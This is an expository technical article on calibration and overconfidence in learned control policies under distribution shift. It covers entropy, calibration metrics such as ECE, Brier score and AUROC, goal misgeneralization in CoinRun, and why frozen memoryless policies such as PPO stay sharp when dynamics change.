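# Confident but wrong behaviour in learned control policies: calibration of action choice under distribution shift

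## Policies, action distributions and changed environments

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a controller keeps a pole upright on a small cart by pushing the cart left or right. A controller trained at ordinary gravity may drop the pole when gravity in the simulator rises from 9.8 to 15 metres per second squared, and still put nearly all its probability on one of the two pushes at every step of the fall. Li calls such an agent "confident but wrong" in *RSCA*, a study of controllers that switch to slower planning when conditions change.

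The controller in this example is a learned control policy, a neural network that turns an agent's observations into a probability distribution over its available actions. Developers usually train such a policy in one setting, often a simulator, and run it in another, and the two rarely match exactly. The network's output probabilities look like a measure of its confidence. Whether they can be read that way after the environment changes depends on how training produced them and on exactly what changed.

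### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and gives a reward r, a number that scores the step. The return is the total reward over an episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, also gives a discounted version, in which a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. The dynamics, P(s′|s,a), are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action.

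In the standard version of cart-pole, documented on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, it pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off the edge of the display, or 500 steps have passed, so the highest possible return is 500. Gravity affects how the pole moves, but it is not one of the four numbers the policy receives.

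In many tasks the agent does not receive the full state, only an observation o of it, such as a camera image. The literature often writes π(a|s) for the policy even where π(a|o) would be more accurate. With that shorthand, the probability that a policy π produces a particular sequence of states and actions τ is

P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · π(aₜ|sₜ)

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. Training can alter only the last factor. The other two belong to the environment, and a policy that earns high returns does so in combination with the particular ρ₀ and P that it met in training.

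A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns π by trial and error. It repeatedly runs the current policy, records the returns, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by higher returns become more probable in the states where the agent took them. Imitation learning needs no reward. It uses observations paired with actions from a human or an existing controller, and training raises the probability that the network gives to the demonstrated action. The same action probabilities can therefore mean different things under the two methods. If half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, a good imitator gives each direction a probability near 0.5, while a reinforcement learner that found both directions equally rewarding may give almost all the probability to one of them.

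### Action distributions and entropy

Where the actions form a short list, the network usually ends in a softmax. It computes one number z for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of zero gives 50/50, a gap of about 4.6 gives 99/1, and a gap of about 9.2 gives 99.99/0.01. The probabilities add up to one for any input, including inputs unlike anything in training.

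For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, policies commonly use a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. OpenAI describes two ways of setting σ. A network can compute it from the state, or it can be a standalone parameter that is learned in training but does not depend on the state. OpenAI's own tutorial implementations of several algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), take the second approach. After training, σ is then the same in every state and environment, so it cannot show where the policy is more uncertain. Some policies have no spread at all because they output a single action.

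Entropy condenses the spread of a distribution into one number. For a list of actions it is

H = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

in units called nats. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the sum is 0.99 × 0.01005 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. For 0.5 and 0.5 it is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, the most that two actions allow. Li gives entropies of about 0.01 for trained policies, which with two actions means roughly 99.87% on one of them. A distribution like that is sharp. The scale depends on the number of actions, so 0.693 nats is complete indecision between two actions but only half the maximum for four.

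The differential entropy of a Gaussian policy is ½ ln(2πeσ²) per action dimension (here π is the circle constant), which is 1.42 nats when σ is 1 and −0.88 when σ is 0.1. It can be negative, and it changes with the units used to measure torque, so an entropy threshold that suits one robot is meaningless on another. The formula doesn't include the mean, so a Gaussian policy's preferred action can change from good to disastrous with no change in entropy.

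In both forms, entropy measures how the policy spreads its probability over actions. It does not measure how often the favoured action succeeds, which also depends on the environment. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence expressed in the policy's action probabilities and the observed frequency of success.

### Four kinds of change

Researchers use "distribution shift" loosely. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, take it as any difference between the training and test distributions, one that in reinforcement learning can lower expected returns. That covers a great deal, and it leaves open which part of the environment differs. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from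 the joint probability of everything that happens in one step and split it into factors:

p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

A shift, on their account, is a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate these factors.

A change in dynamics alters p(s′|s,a). For example, if gravity is higher in cart-pole, the same push from the same tilt leads to a different next state.

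A change in observations alters p(o|s) but not the world. In a grid-world experiment, where an agent moves across a board of cells towards a target, Wibowo and colleagues shifted the agent's view by one cell along both axes. The walls and target stayed in place, but the agent's observations of them were wrong.

A change in starting state means that episodes begin from a different distribution of states. Gymnasium picks the starting value of each of cart-pole's four state variables randomly between −0.05 and 0.05, which puts the pole within about three degrees of upright, and lets the user widen the range. A policy trained on the narrow range meets this kind of change when the pole starts at a steeper tilt.

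The last kind concerns the cue that marked the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from touching a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the agents never had to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents dodged the obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze variant, the experimenters trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun failure and reports that scattering the training coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in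 it.

Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for the moved coin. They treat any layout fixed at the start of an episode, including the target's position, as part of the starting state. The moved coin is still worth separating from other changes when studying confident error, because the agent's actions work as they did in training. At high gravity, the cart-pole controller's pushes no longer have the effect they had in training, whereas in CoinRun the agent's jumps still work and it competently reaches the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

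The last two components that can change are the reward rule and the policy's implementation. A policy that has stopped learning does not take reward as input, so a new reward rule changes its score but not its choices. The implementation changes when, for example, engineers round a network's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware.

In this scheme, a policy can meet new states without any shift, as long as the rule that generates them stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The board looks different at every moment, but the dynamics change only if the obstacles begin to move two cells, or at random. Likewise, a cart-pole policy that lets the pole drift to eight degrees during an ordinary episode has reached a state it may have seen rarely, but the physics are unchanged. The distinction matters for any warning signal, because a detector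 of unfamiliar states can raise an alarm when no rule has changed and can miss a changed rule when the states still look familiar.

A shift can be undetectable from observations alone. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

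It is useful to label the kind of change because policies that survive one kind do not usually survive the others. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results for a simulated two-legged runner trained with PPO, whose average return was 5,751 under normal conditions. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut the return to 901, while adding it to the actions cut the return to 3,790. Action noise counts as a change in dynamics in this taxonomy because the chosen action now leads to different next states. Equal amounts of noise may not be equally severe disturbances, so the comparison does not prove that observation shifts are worse in general.

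Which of two methods performs better can depend on how the environment changes. On simulated robot-hand tasks, the vision-based methods PIE-G and SGQN had similar success rates in training, about 86% and 89%. Under drastic colour changes, PIE-G's success rate was 60% and SGQN's was 32%. Under drastic changes in camera position, PIE-G's was 16% and SGQN's was 51%. Testing only colour changes would therefore have favoured the method that did worse when the camera position changed.

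### Frozen weights and memory

A policy is frozen if its weights do not change after training, and many deployed policies are tested this way. Fujimoto and colleagues run trained agents and introduce a disturbance halfway through the run. They then compare the scores with those from an undisturbed run of the same agents with the same random seeds. The difference in scores measures the effect of the disturbance.

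A policy that keeps learning differs from a frozen one because its action distribution can change as new rewards arrive. Wibowo and colleagues trained three algorithms in a grid world for 250 episodes, changed one component, and trained them for 150 more. DQN, which estimates the value of each action and favours the highest, had an average success rate of 96% shortly before the change. Afterwards it averaged 44% when the view was displaced and 80% when the obstacles began to move. PPO averaged 73% beforehand, then 76% with the displaced view and 46% with the moving obstacles. These are means of five runs that varied widely, but they suggest that the ranking of shifts by difficulty depends on the algorithm. They are also weak evidence about frozen policies, which cannot recover through further training.

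Policies also differ in whether they use memory. A memoryless policy computes its action distribution from the current observation alone. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues were memoryless, using feedforward networks that took the pixels on the screen as input. A history-dependent policy also uses earlier observations and actions, either as a longer input or through a recurrent network, which carries an internal record from step to step. In cart-pole, the four numbers observed at one instant are compatible with any gravity. Two successive observations, together with the push between them, show how fast the pole accelerated, from which a network could in principle work out that gravity has risen.

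A policy can therefore adapt even when its weights are frozen. RL² trains a recurrent network across many tasks, and the trained network adjusts to an unfamiliar maze over several attempts because its memory of the first attempt carries over to the second. A later method, PSBL, does something similar on a simulated walking robot whose mass, damping and friction differ from those in training. Wibowo and colleagues treat such memory as internal to the policy and classify both cases by the change between training and test, which puts them under the same heading as a frozen policy without memory. For the question of confidence, however, the two kinds of policy differ greatly, because a policy with memory has evidence of the change among its inputs that a memoryless one may lack.

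## What it would mean for an action choice to be calibrated

Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often some event happens. An action distribution doesn't come with such an event attached, so anyone who calls a policy overconfident has to choose one. Suppose a cart-pole policy gives a probability of 0.95 to pushing left. If the agent draws its actions from this distribution, it will push left 95% of the time in that state, so the probability is correct by construction as a prediction of what the agent will do. But this doesn't tell us whether pushing left is a good idea.

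### Candidate events

The event could be that the chosen action is the best one, meaning that no other action has a higher expected return if the agent acts optimally from then on. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines it this way and breaks ties arbitrarily, so that exactly one action per state counts as optimal. A policy is calibrated for this event if its preferred action is the best one in 95% of the states where it gives that action a probability of 0.95. Checking this requires the true value of every action, which researchers can compute for small, fully specified environments but rarely for a robot.

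Checking whether the action matches an expert's is easier, because it needs only demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) calibrates an imitation policy for expert agreement by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. T is chosen to best fit a set of expert demonstrations. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it, but the ranking of the actions stays the same. With T = 4.6, for example, a 99/1 split becomes 73/27, and a controller that always takes the top action behaves the same in both cases. Godwin (2026) also notes in *CalVLA* that rescaling a robot policy's logits can change its confidence without changing its action.

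A robot's operator usually cares more about whether the episode will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use this event. They write Y = 1 for success and C for the reported confidence, and call a policy perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1.

A robot's policy is calibrated if, for example, the robot completes 80% of the trials with a reported confidence of 80%. Zollo and Zemel study vision-language-action models, which build on pretrained vision-language models and turn images and an instruction into motor commands. These models give probabilities for the next movement but not for success, so Zollo and Zemel use the movement probabilities as a proxy for the probability of success and test how well this works.

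The event can also be defined by the return. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, define success as a return that reaches a threshold. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022), the user sets the target, and a predictor estimates the probability that the policy will reach it. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead calibrate a predicted return. For states with the same predicted value, the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state should average to that value. They call this requirement weak because errors can cancel within a group. A predictor that gives 100 to two equally common kinds of state, one worth 60 and the other 140, can pass the test while being wrong about every state.

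One policy can be calibrated for one of these events and badly miscalibrated for another. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give an example with two steps and two actions. At the first step, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. At the second, neither earns anything. The demonstrator always takes the rewarded action and then picks at random, and the learned policy copies this exactly. At the second step, the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the demonstrator's choice. But every episode succeeds, so 0.5 is far too low as a forecast of success. They suggest a practical counterpart in which a robot arm moves with nothing in its grip. Opening or closing the gripper then makes no difference, and a policy that imitates people who did either at random will look very unsure.

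The probability a controller assigns to its chosen action also depends on the number of options. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, trained two controllers to choose among 729 ways of setting up a language-model agent, which differed in prompt style, memory, planning and so on. The average probability of the chosen set-up was 0.0014, or about 1/729, while the agent succeeded at 64% of its tasks under one controller and 58% under the other. As a measure of confidence in success, 0.0014 is far too low, but it reflects the number of set-ups available. A controller equally indifferent between two set-ups would give each a probability of 0.5.

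Researchers sometimes use the word "calibrated" without specifying an event whose frequency could be checked against the stated probability. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) describes a robot policy's confidence scores as "probabilistically well calibrated" based on a resampling test. When the policy redrew the 70% of action tokens (the discrete units that encode its movements) with the lowest confidence, 60.6% of them changed. When it redrew the 70% with the highest confidence, 15.1% changed. High-confidence choices were more stable, but the test does not compare a stated probability with an observed frequency.

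### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose we have N episodes, each with a confidence cᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups episodes with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of episodes in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that succeeded, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its observed success rate on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. The return predictor in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* had an ECE of 0.013 on the video game StarCraft 2, whereas Paul's controllers had an ECE of 0.607.

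The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, or log-loss, score each episode separately, so they need no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log-loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss penalises confident failures more heavily. A failure at 0.99 confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.61 to the log-loss sum. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, while the log-loss penalty doubles to 9.21.

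Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

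Suppose a robot's monitor reports a confidence of 0.95 in every episode. At first the robot succeeds 95% of the time. Then the dynamics change and its success rate falls to 40%, but the monitor still reports 0.95. The table gives this monitor's scores before and after the change, then the scores of two other monitors at the same 40% success rate.

| Reported confidence | Success rate | Calibration gap (ECE) | Brier | Log-loss | AUROC |
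|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.95 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.5425 | 1.82 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.40 | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 for successes, 0.80 for failures | 40% | 0.52 | 0.388 | 1.01 | 1 |

After the change, the squared error is 0.05² in 40% of episodes and 0.95² in the other 60%, so the Brier score is 0.5425. The forecasts are the same as before, and only the outcomes differ. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call calibration a joint property of the predictions and the events. A monitor can therefore lose calibration even when its output does not change.

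Resetting the confidence to a constant 0.40 closes the gap completely. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts in a way that shows what is left. If F is the forecast and η(F) is the true success rate among cases with that forecast, then

Brier = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))].

The first term is calibration error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. For the monitor stuck at 0.95, these are 0.55² = 0.3025 and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The reset removes only the calibration error. The new monitor still gives every episode the same number, so it doesn't help an operator identify episodes that will fail and stop them early.

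The monitor in the last row is badly calibrated but much more useful. Every success scores higher than every failure, so mapping 0.90 to 1 and 0.80 to 0 would make it perfect. Remapping a constant score only gives another constant, which still can't separate successes from failures. Van der Laan and Kallus similarly prove that recalibrating predicted returns can correct systematic errors but cannot recover information about the state that the original prediction left out.

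Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. By that standard, the constant forecast of 0.40 is calibrated but not sharp. Their recommendation concerns forecasts of outcomes, and a forecast of success is sharp when it is close to 0 or 1. A policy's action distribution can be sharp even when its success forecast is not. For example, a policy can assign probability 0.999 to pushing left in a state from which it succeeds 40% of the time.

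Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that the predictor of success with the lowest Brier score is a value function, the expected return given what has happened so far and the action just chosen. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the probability of success. It is a different kind of quantity from an action probability because it depends on the dynamics, which determine what the action leads to, while the action probabilities of a frozen, memoryless policy depend only on the current observation.

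### Hard cases

A flat action distribution can reflect indifference rather than ignorance. In the earlier example, where the routes to the left and right of the obstacle are equally good, a policy that gives each route 0.5 isn't missing any knowledge, and it succeeds as often as one that always goes left. The best-action event handles this case badly. If ties go to the left by convention, the flat policy wrongly counts as underconfident. If the event is instead that the action is among the best, it is true of both actions with probability 1, but no distribution can assign 1 to both because its probabilities must sum to 1.

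Another difficult case is a task that no controller can complete after the shift. Suppose gravity in cart-pole becomes so strong that the cart's fixed force can't bring a leaning pole back upright. Pushing towards the side on which the pole leans still delays the fall, and since every step earns a reward, it is still the best action. A policy that gives this push a probability of 0.999 is right about the best action and would match an expert, yet every episode fails. As a forecast of success, 0.999 is almost completely wrong, but making the policy less sharp would only bring the pole down sooner. A sharp distribution and a failed episode therefore don't show that the policy chose badly unless we also know that a better action was available.

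Zollo and Zemel discuss a robot that has already made an irreversible mistake. An estimate of eventual success should then fall towards zero, but the policy may still give a high probability to its next movement, such as an attempt to recover or the motion that normally ends the task. That movement may even be sensible. They offer this as an explanation for why, in their data, confidence predicted success less well near the end of an episode. This failure can occur without any change in the environment, because the policy's probabilities are about the next movement and the success label is about the whole episode.

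### Whether action probabilities are beliefs

One could object that calling an action distribution overconfident is a category error, because the distribution is a device for getting reward or exploring, not a set of beliefs. In a fully observed environment with fixed rules, some optimal policy always puts probability 1 on one action in each state, and a learner that finds such a policy has done what it was trained to do.

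A popular family of reinforcement learning algorithms, including soft Q-learning, treats control as a problem of probabilistic inference. These algorithms make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated return, and the literature often describes the result as the posterior probability that the action is optimal. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that this number is generally not close to the probability the agent should assign given its evidence.

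Their example is a single choice among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 or −2, which the agent considers equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. Actions 1 and 2 therefore each have a 0.5 probability of being the best, and the others cannot be the best. But action 2 has an expected reward of 0, so with ten actions and unscaled rewards, an exponential rule gives it a probability of about 0.04, while each of the eight actions that cannot be the best gets about 0.11.

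Some policies do act on beliefs. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that would be best there, so in this example it picks actions 1 and 2 half the time each. But sampling a new action from correct beliefs at every step can be a bad way to explore. Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a chain of states where the reward at the far end is either +1 or −1, and the agent starts out believing both are equally likely. At each state, the agent can move right for a small negative reward or leave for zero reward. Moving right is the best action with probability 0.5. An agent that moves right with that probability at every state takes about half a million episodes to cross a chain with 19 such choices. The ideal agent always moves right, even though its evidence gives that action only an even chance of being best, and it learns the final reward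 in one episode.

I find the objection convincing as a claim about policies.

This argument has less force for imitation policies, whose probabilities are forecasts of the demonstrator's choices. It also stops applying once someone uses the probabilities as a warning signal. An engineer who has a robot call for help when its action confidence drops is treating that confidence as a forecast of trouble, and can be wrong about how accurate that forecast is. Paul considers a similar rule that would pass a task to a human when the controller's confidence is low. The probabilities were near 0.0014 in almost every episode, so the rule could not separate the tasks that needed a human from the ones that didn't.

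The same concern motivates research on language models that make decisions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, want confidence estimates that a larger system can use to decide when to rely on the model and when to fall back on something else. They found that reinforcement learning improved task performance but made the models extremely overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning on examples left them much better calibrated, even under distribution shift. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that such overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole answers for being correct. These results apply only partly to control, because a language model's answer is right or wrong in itself, whereas the success of a push on a cart depends on the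 physics and on every later push.

"Overconfident" therefore best describes how someone uses a policy's probabilities. A policy with an entropy of 0.01 may be an excellent controller even if its probabilities are useless for warning that it is about to fail.

### Calibrated dynamics models

Some agents do make forecasts that experience can check directly. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a dynamics model, T̂(s′|s,a), which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it plans by comparing the predicted results of different actions. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) calls such a model calibrated if the transitions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. For continuous states, the equivalent is that the true next state falls below the model's predicted 90th percentile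 90% of the time. The agent observes the true next state after every step, so checking these predictions doesn't require an expert or waiting for the episode to end.

Miscalibration here leads to bad plans. Suppose an action leads to a good state worth +1 with a true probability of 0.8, and otherwise to a bad state worth −1. Its expected reward is 0.6. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6 instead, the estimated reward is only 0.2, and the planner may choose a worse action. To correct such errors, Malik and colleagues set aside some of the recorded transitions and use them to fit a function that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The agent then plans with the corrected model.

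Malik and colleagues also prove that, in an environment with discrete states, a policy has the same value under a calibrated model as under the true dynamics. This value is an average over the states the policy visits in the long run, and the model must be calibrated over those states and the actions the policy takes there. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a model that ignores the current state and action, and always predicts each next state with its long-run frequency, meets the condition. Such a model gets the policy's average value right but is useless for choosing between actions. Malik and colleagues therefore want models to be sharp as well as calibrated, though they argue that calibration matters more. They also point out that planning with an uncalibrated model can still work well if the model ranks the actions correctly.

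In the experiments, recalibration usually helped. One task was to manage a supermarket's stock of perishable goods, using sales records from Ecuador. Calibrating the model reduced the total of wasted items and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. The calibrated planner wasted more food but ran out of stock much less often. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the calibrated agent reached state-of-the-art performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method.

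The theorem requires calibration under the true dynamics, so it does not protect a model against a change in those dynamics. A cart-pole model calibrated at ordinary gravity will mispredict the pole's motion at 15 metres per second squared, and the agent has to collect new transitions before it can recalibrate.

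## Why the action distribution stays sharp when the dynamics change

A frozen, memoryless policy takes one observation as input and outputs the same action distribution for that observation even when the dynamics change. When a learned dynamics model goes out of date, comparing its predicted next state with the actual one reveals its errors. The policy doesn't predict the next state, so this check isn't available for it.

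### The missing input

When the dynamics change, a policy's action distribution π(a|o) stays the same for every observation o if three conditions hold. The policy's weights do not change after training. The network computes the distribution from the current observation alone. The quantity that changed, such as gravity, is not part of the observation, and the sensors work as they did before. Under these conditions, the same observation gives the same output because the weights are the same. For example, if a cart-pole policy gives a left push a probability of 0.9987 at some tilt and speed under ordinary gravity, it gives that push the same probability at the same tilt and speed under any other gravity. This conclusion follows logically from the conditions, so an experiment can only test whether they hold for a given policy.

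A one-dimensional example shows how far control can deteriorate in the meantime. Let x be a cart's distance from its target, and let the dynamics be

x′ = x + b·u

where u is the action and b is the strength of the motor. The policy is Gaussian, with mean −0.9x and standard deviation 0.05. If the agent always takes the mean action, then x′ = (1 − 0.9b)x. With the training value b = 1, each step shrinks the error to a tenth. With a stronger motor, b = 2.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.25, so the cart overshoots the target and ends up further away on the other side.

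| Step | Error, b = 1 | Error, b = 2.5 | Entropy in both cases (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.58 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.25 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.56 | −1.58 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | −3.05 | −1.58 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.31 | −1.58 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 86.7 | −1.58 |

The entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 0.05²), which doesn't depend on x or b. Sampling the actions instead of taking the mean doesn't stabilise the controller. With b = 2.5, a cart that starts on target is pushed off it by the action noise, and after 20 steps its error has a standard deviation of about 14.

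The task is still easy with the stronger motor, since u = −0.4x would take the cart to the target in one step. But at x = 1 that action lies ten standard deviations from the policy's mean, so the agent will practically never sample it. The error shrinks over time when b is between 0 and about 2.22 and grows when b is larger, but the entropy is −1.58 nats in both cases, so it does not indicate where control breaks down.

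One step would be enough to detect the new motor. The cart moves from 1 to −1.25 after an action of −0.9, so b must be −2.25/−0.9 = 2.5. But a memoryless policy can't do this calculation because it doesn't receive the previous position or the previous action.

Researchers often report entropy averaged over an episode, and this average can change. It is

H̄ = Σₒ d(o) · H(π(·|o))

where d(o) is the share of time steps that the agent spends at observation o. A change in dynamics alters d but leaves every H(π(·|o)) as it was. In the motor example all of these entropies are equal, so the average cannot move either. In a policy whose entropy varies between observations, the average moves only because the agent visits different ones.

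### Optimal policies are deterministic

The missing input explains why the distribution doesn't change, but not why it was sharp to begin with. One reason for the sharpness is that a fully observed environment with fixed rules always has a deterministic optimal policy, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves for finitely many states and actions and a discounted return.

Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that samples its action from π(a|s) has an expected return of Σₐ π(a|s)·Q(s,a). This is a weighted average of the Q-values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and moving all the probability to the best action never lowers the expected return. The same holds for continuous actions, where *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) describes the ideal Gaussian policy as one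 with its mean at the optimal action and zero covariance.

Changing the dynamics changes Q and can change the optimal policy, but the new optimal policy can also be deterministic. In the motor example, the action that reaches the target in one step is −x when b = 1 and −0.4x when b = 2.5, and the policy needs no randomness in either case. Good training produces a sharp action distribution in both environments, so you can't tell from its sharpness which one the agent is in.

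An optimal policy in this setting can always be deterministic, but it doesn't always have to be. If a language model has several correct responses to choose from, any mixture of them earns the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* overlooks this when it argues that, without an entropy bonus, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response.

Partial observation weakens the result further. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an optimal memoryless policy can be deterministic at every observation that only one state can produce. Where several hidden states produce the same observation, a random choice may be better. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training conditions create this kind of hidden state even in fully observed tasks.

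### How training removes entropy

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO sharpen the action distribution gradually. For each sampled action, they estimate the advantage A(s,a), the amount by which the action's return exceeds the average from that state under the current policy. They then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of the others.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive what this does to entropy. For a small update, and assuming that the gradients for different actions do not overlap, the change is

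ΔH ∝ −Eₐ[A(s,a) · L(s,a) · π(a|s)]

where L(s,a) is the action's log-probability minus the average log-probability, so it is positive for likely actions. Entropy falls when likely actions turn out well and unlikely ones turn out badly.

Suppose a policy pushes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the returns are 1 for left and 0 for right. The average return is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for left and −0.8 for right, while L is 0.28 for left and −1.11 for right. The product of the advantage and L is positive for both actions, the expectation is 0.071, and entropy falls. If right is the better action instead, the signs flip and entropy rises until right becomes the more likely action, after which entropy falls.

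In the simplest case, a softmax with one adjustable logit per action, the gap between the logits of two actions keeps growing for as long as training continues. Its growth rate is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in returns, where p is the probability of the better action, so growth slows as p approaches 1. The difference in returns affects only the speed, so with enough training an action that is better by 0.01 comes as close to certainty as one that is better by 10. The final probability therefore depends partly on how long training lasted.

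PPO limits each round of updates by ignoring further gains once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%. Petrenko and colleagues show that a round with this limit can cut entropy by at most 20%. The limit slows the loss of entropy but doesn't prevent it. Nineteen cuts of 20% take a two-action policy from 0.693 nats, where both actions are equally likely, to 0.01, the level that Li gives for trained controllers.

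*ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the entropy losses compound because each update samples from a policy that the previous update has narrowed. It also claims that online policy gradients cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus. This holds while likely actions tend to have positive advantages, a pattern that Cui and colleagues found throughout the training of language models. The case where right is the better push shows that the claim is not true in general.

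*ENVS* notes that supervised training, by contrast, brings the policy's entropy in each state to that of the demonstrated actions. An imitation policy is therefore sharp in states where its demonstrators agreed on the action under the original dynamics.

These experiments used language models, but there is similar evidence from control. In *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2022) trained PPO on Hopper Hop, a task for a simulated one-legged robot. The policy's entropy declined as training progressed, even when returns were poor, and other tasks showed similar curves. A policy can therefore have low entropy without having mastered even its training environment. Rahman and Xue kept entropy higher by adding a uniform random number to the Gaussian's mean during updates, which more than tripled PPO's normalised return across 12 simulated control tasks.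 However, the added noise has the same range in every state, so it doesn't show where the policy lacks experience.

### A spread that ignores the state

A Gaussian policy with one σ for all states can't represent uncertainty about a particular state, even if training encouraged it. This design goes back at least to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced PPO's predecessor, and PPO's reference implementation keeps it. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a detailed reproduction of that code, the log standard deviations start at 0, so the policy begins with σ = 1. For simulated robots, the default weight on the entropy bonus is zero, so the training objective doesn't explicitly reward keeping that spread. *REFINEPPO* (2026) still describes a learned vector of log standard deviations as the standard form.

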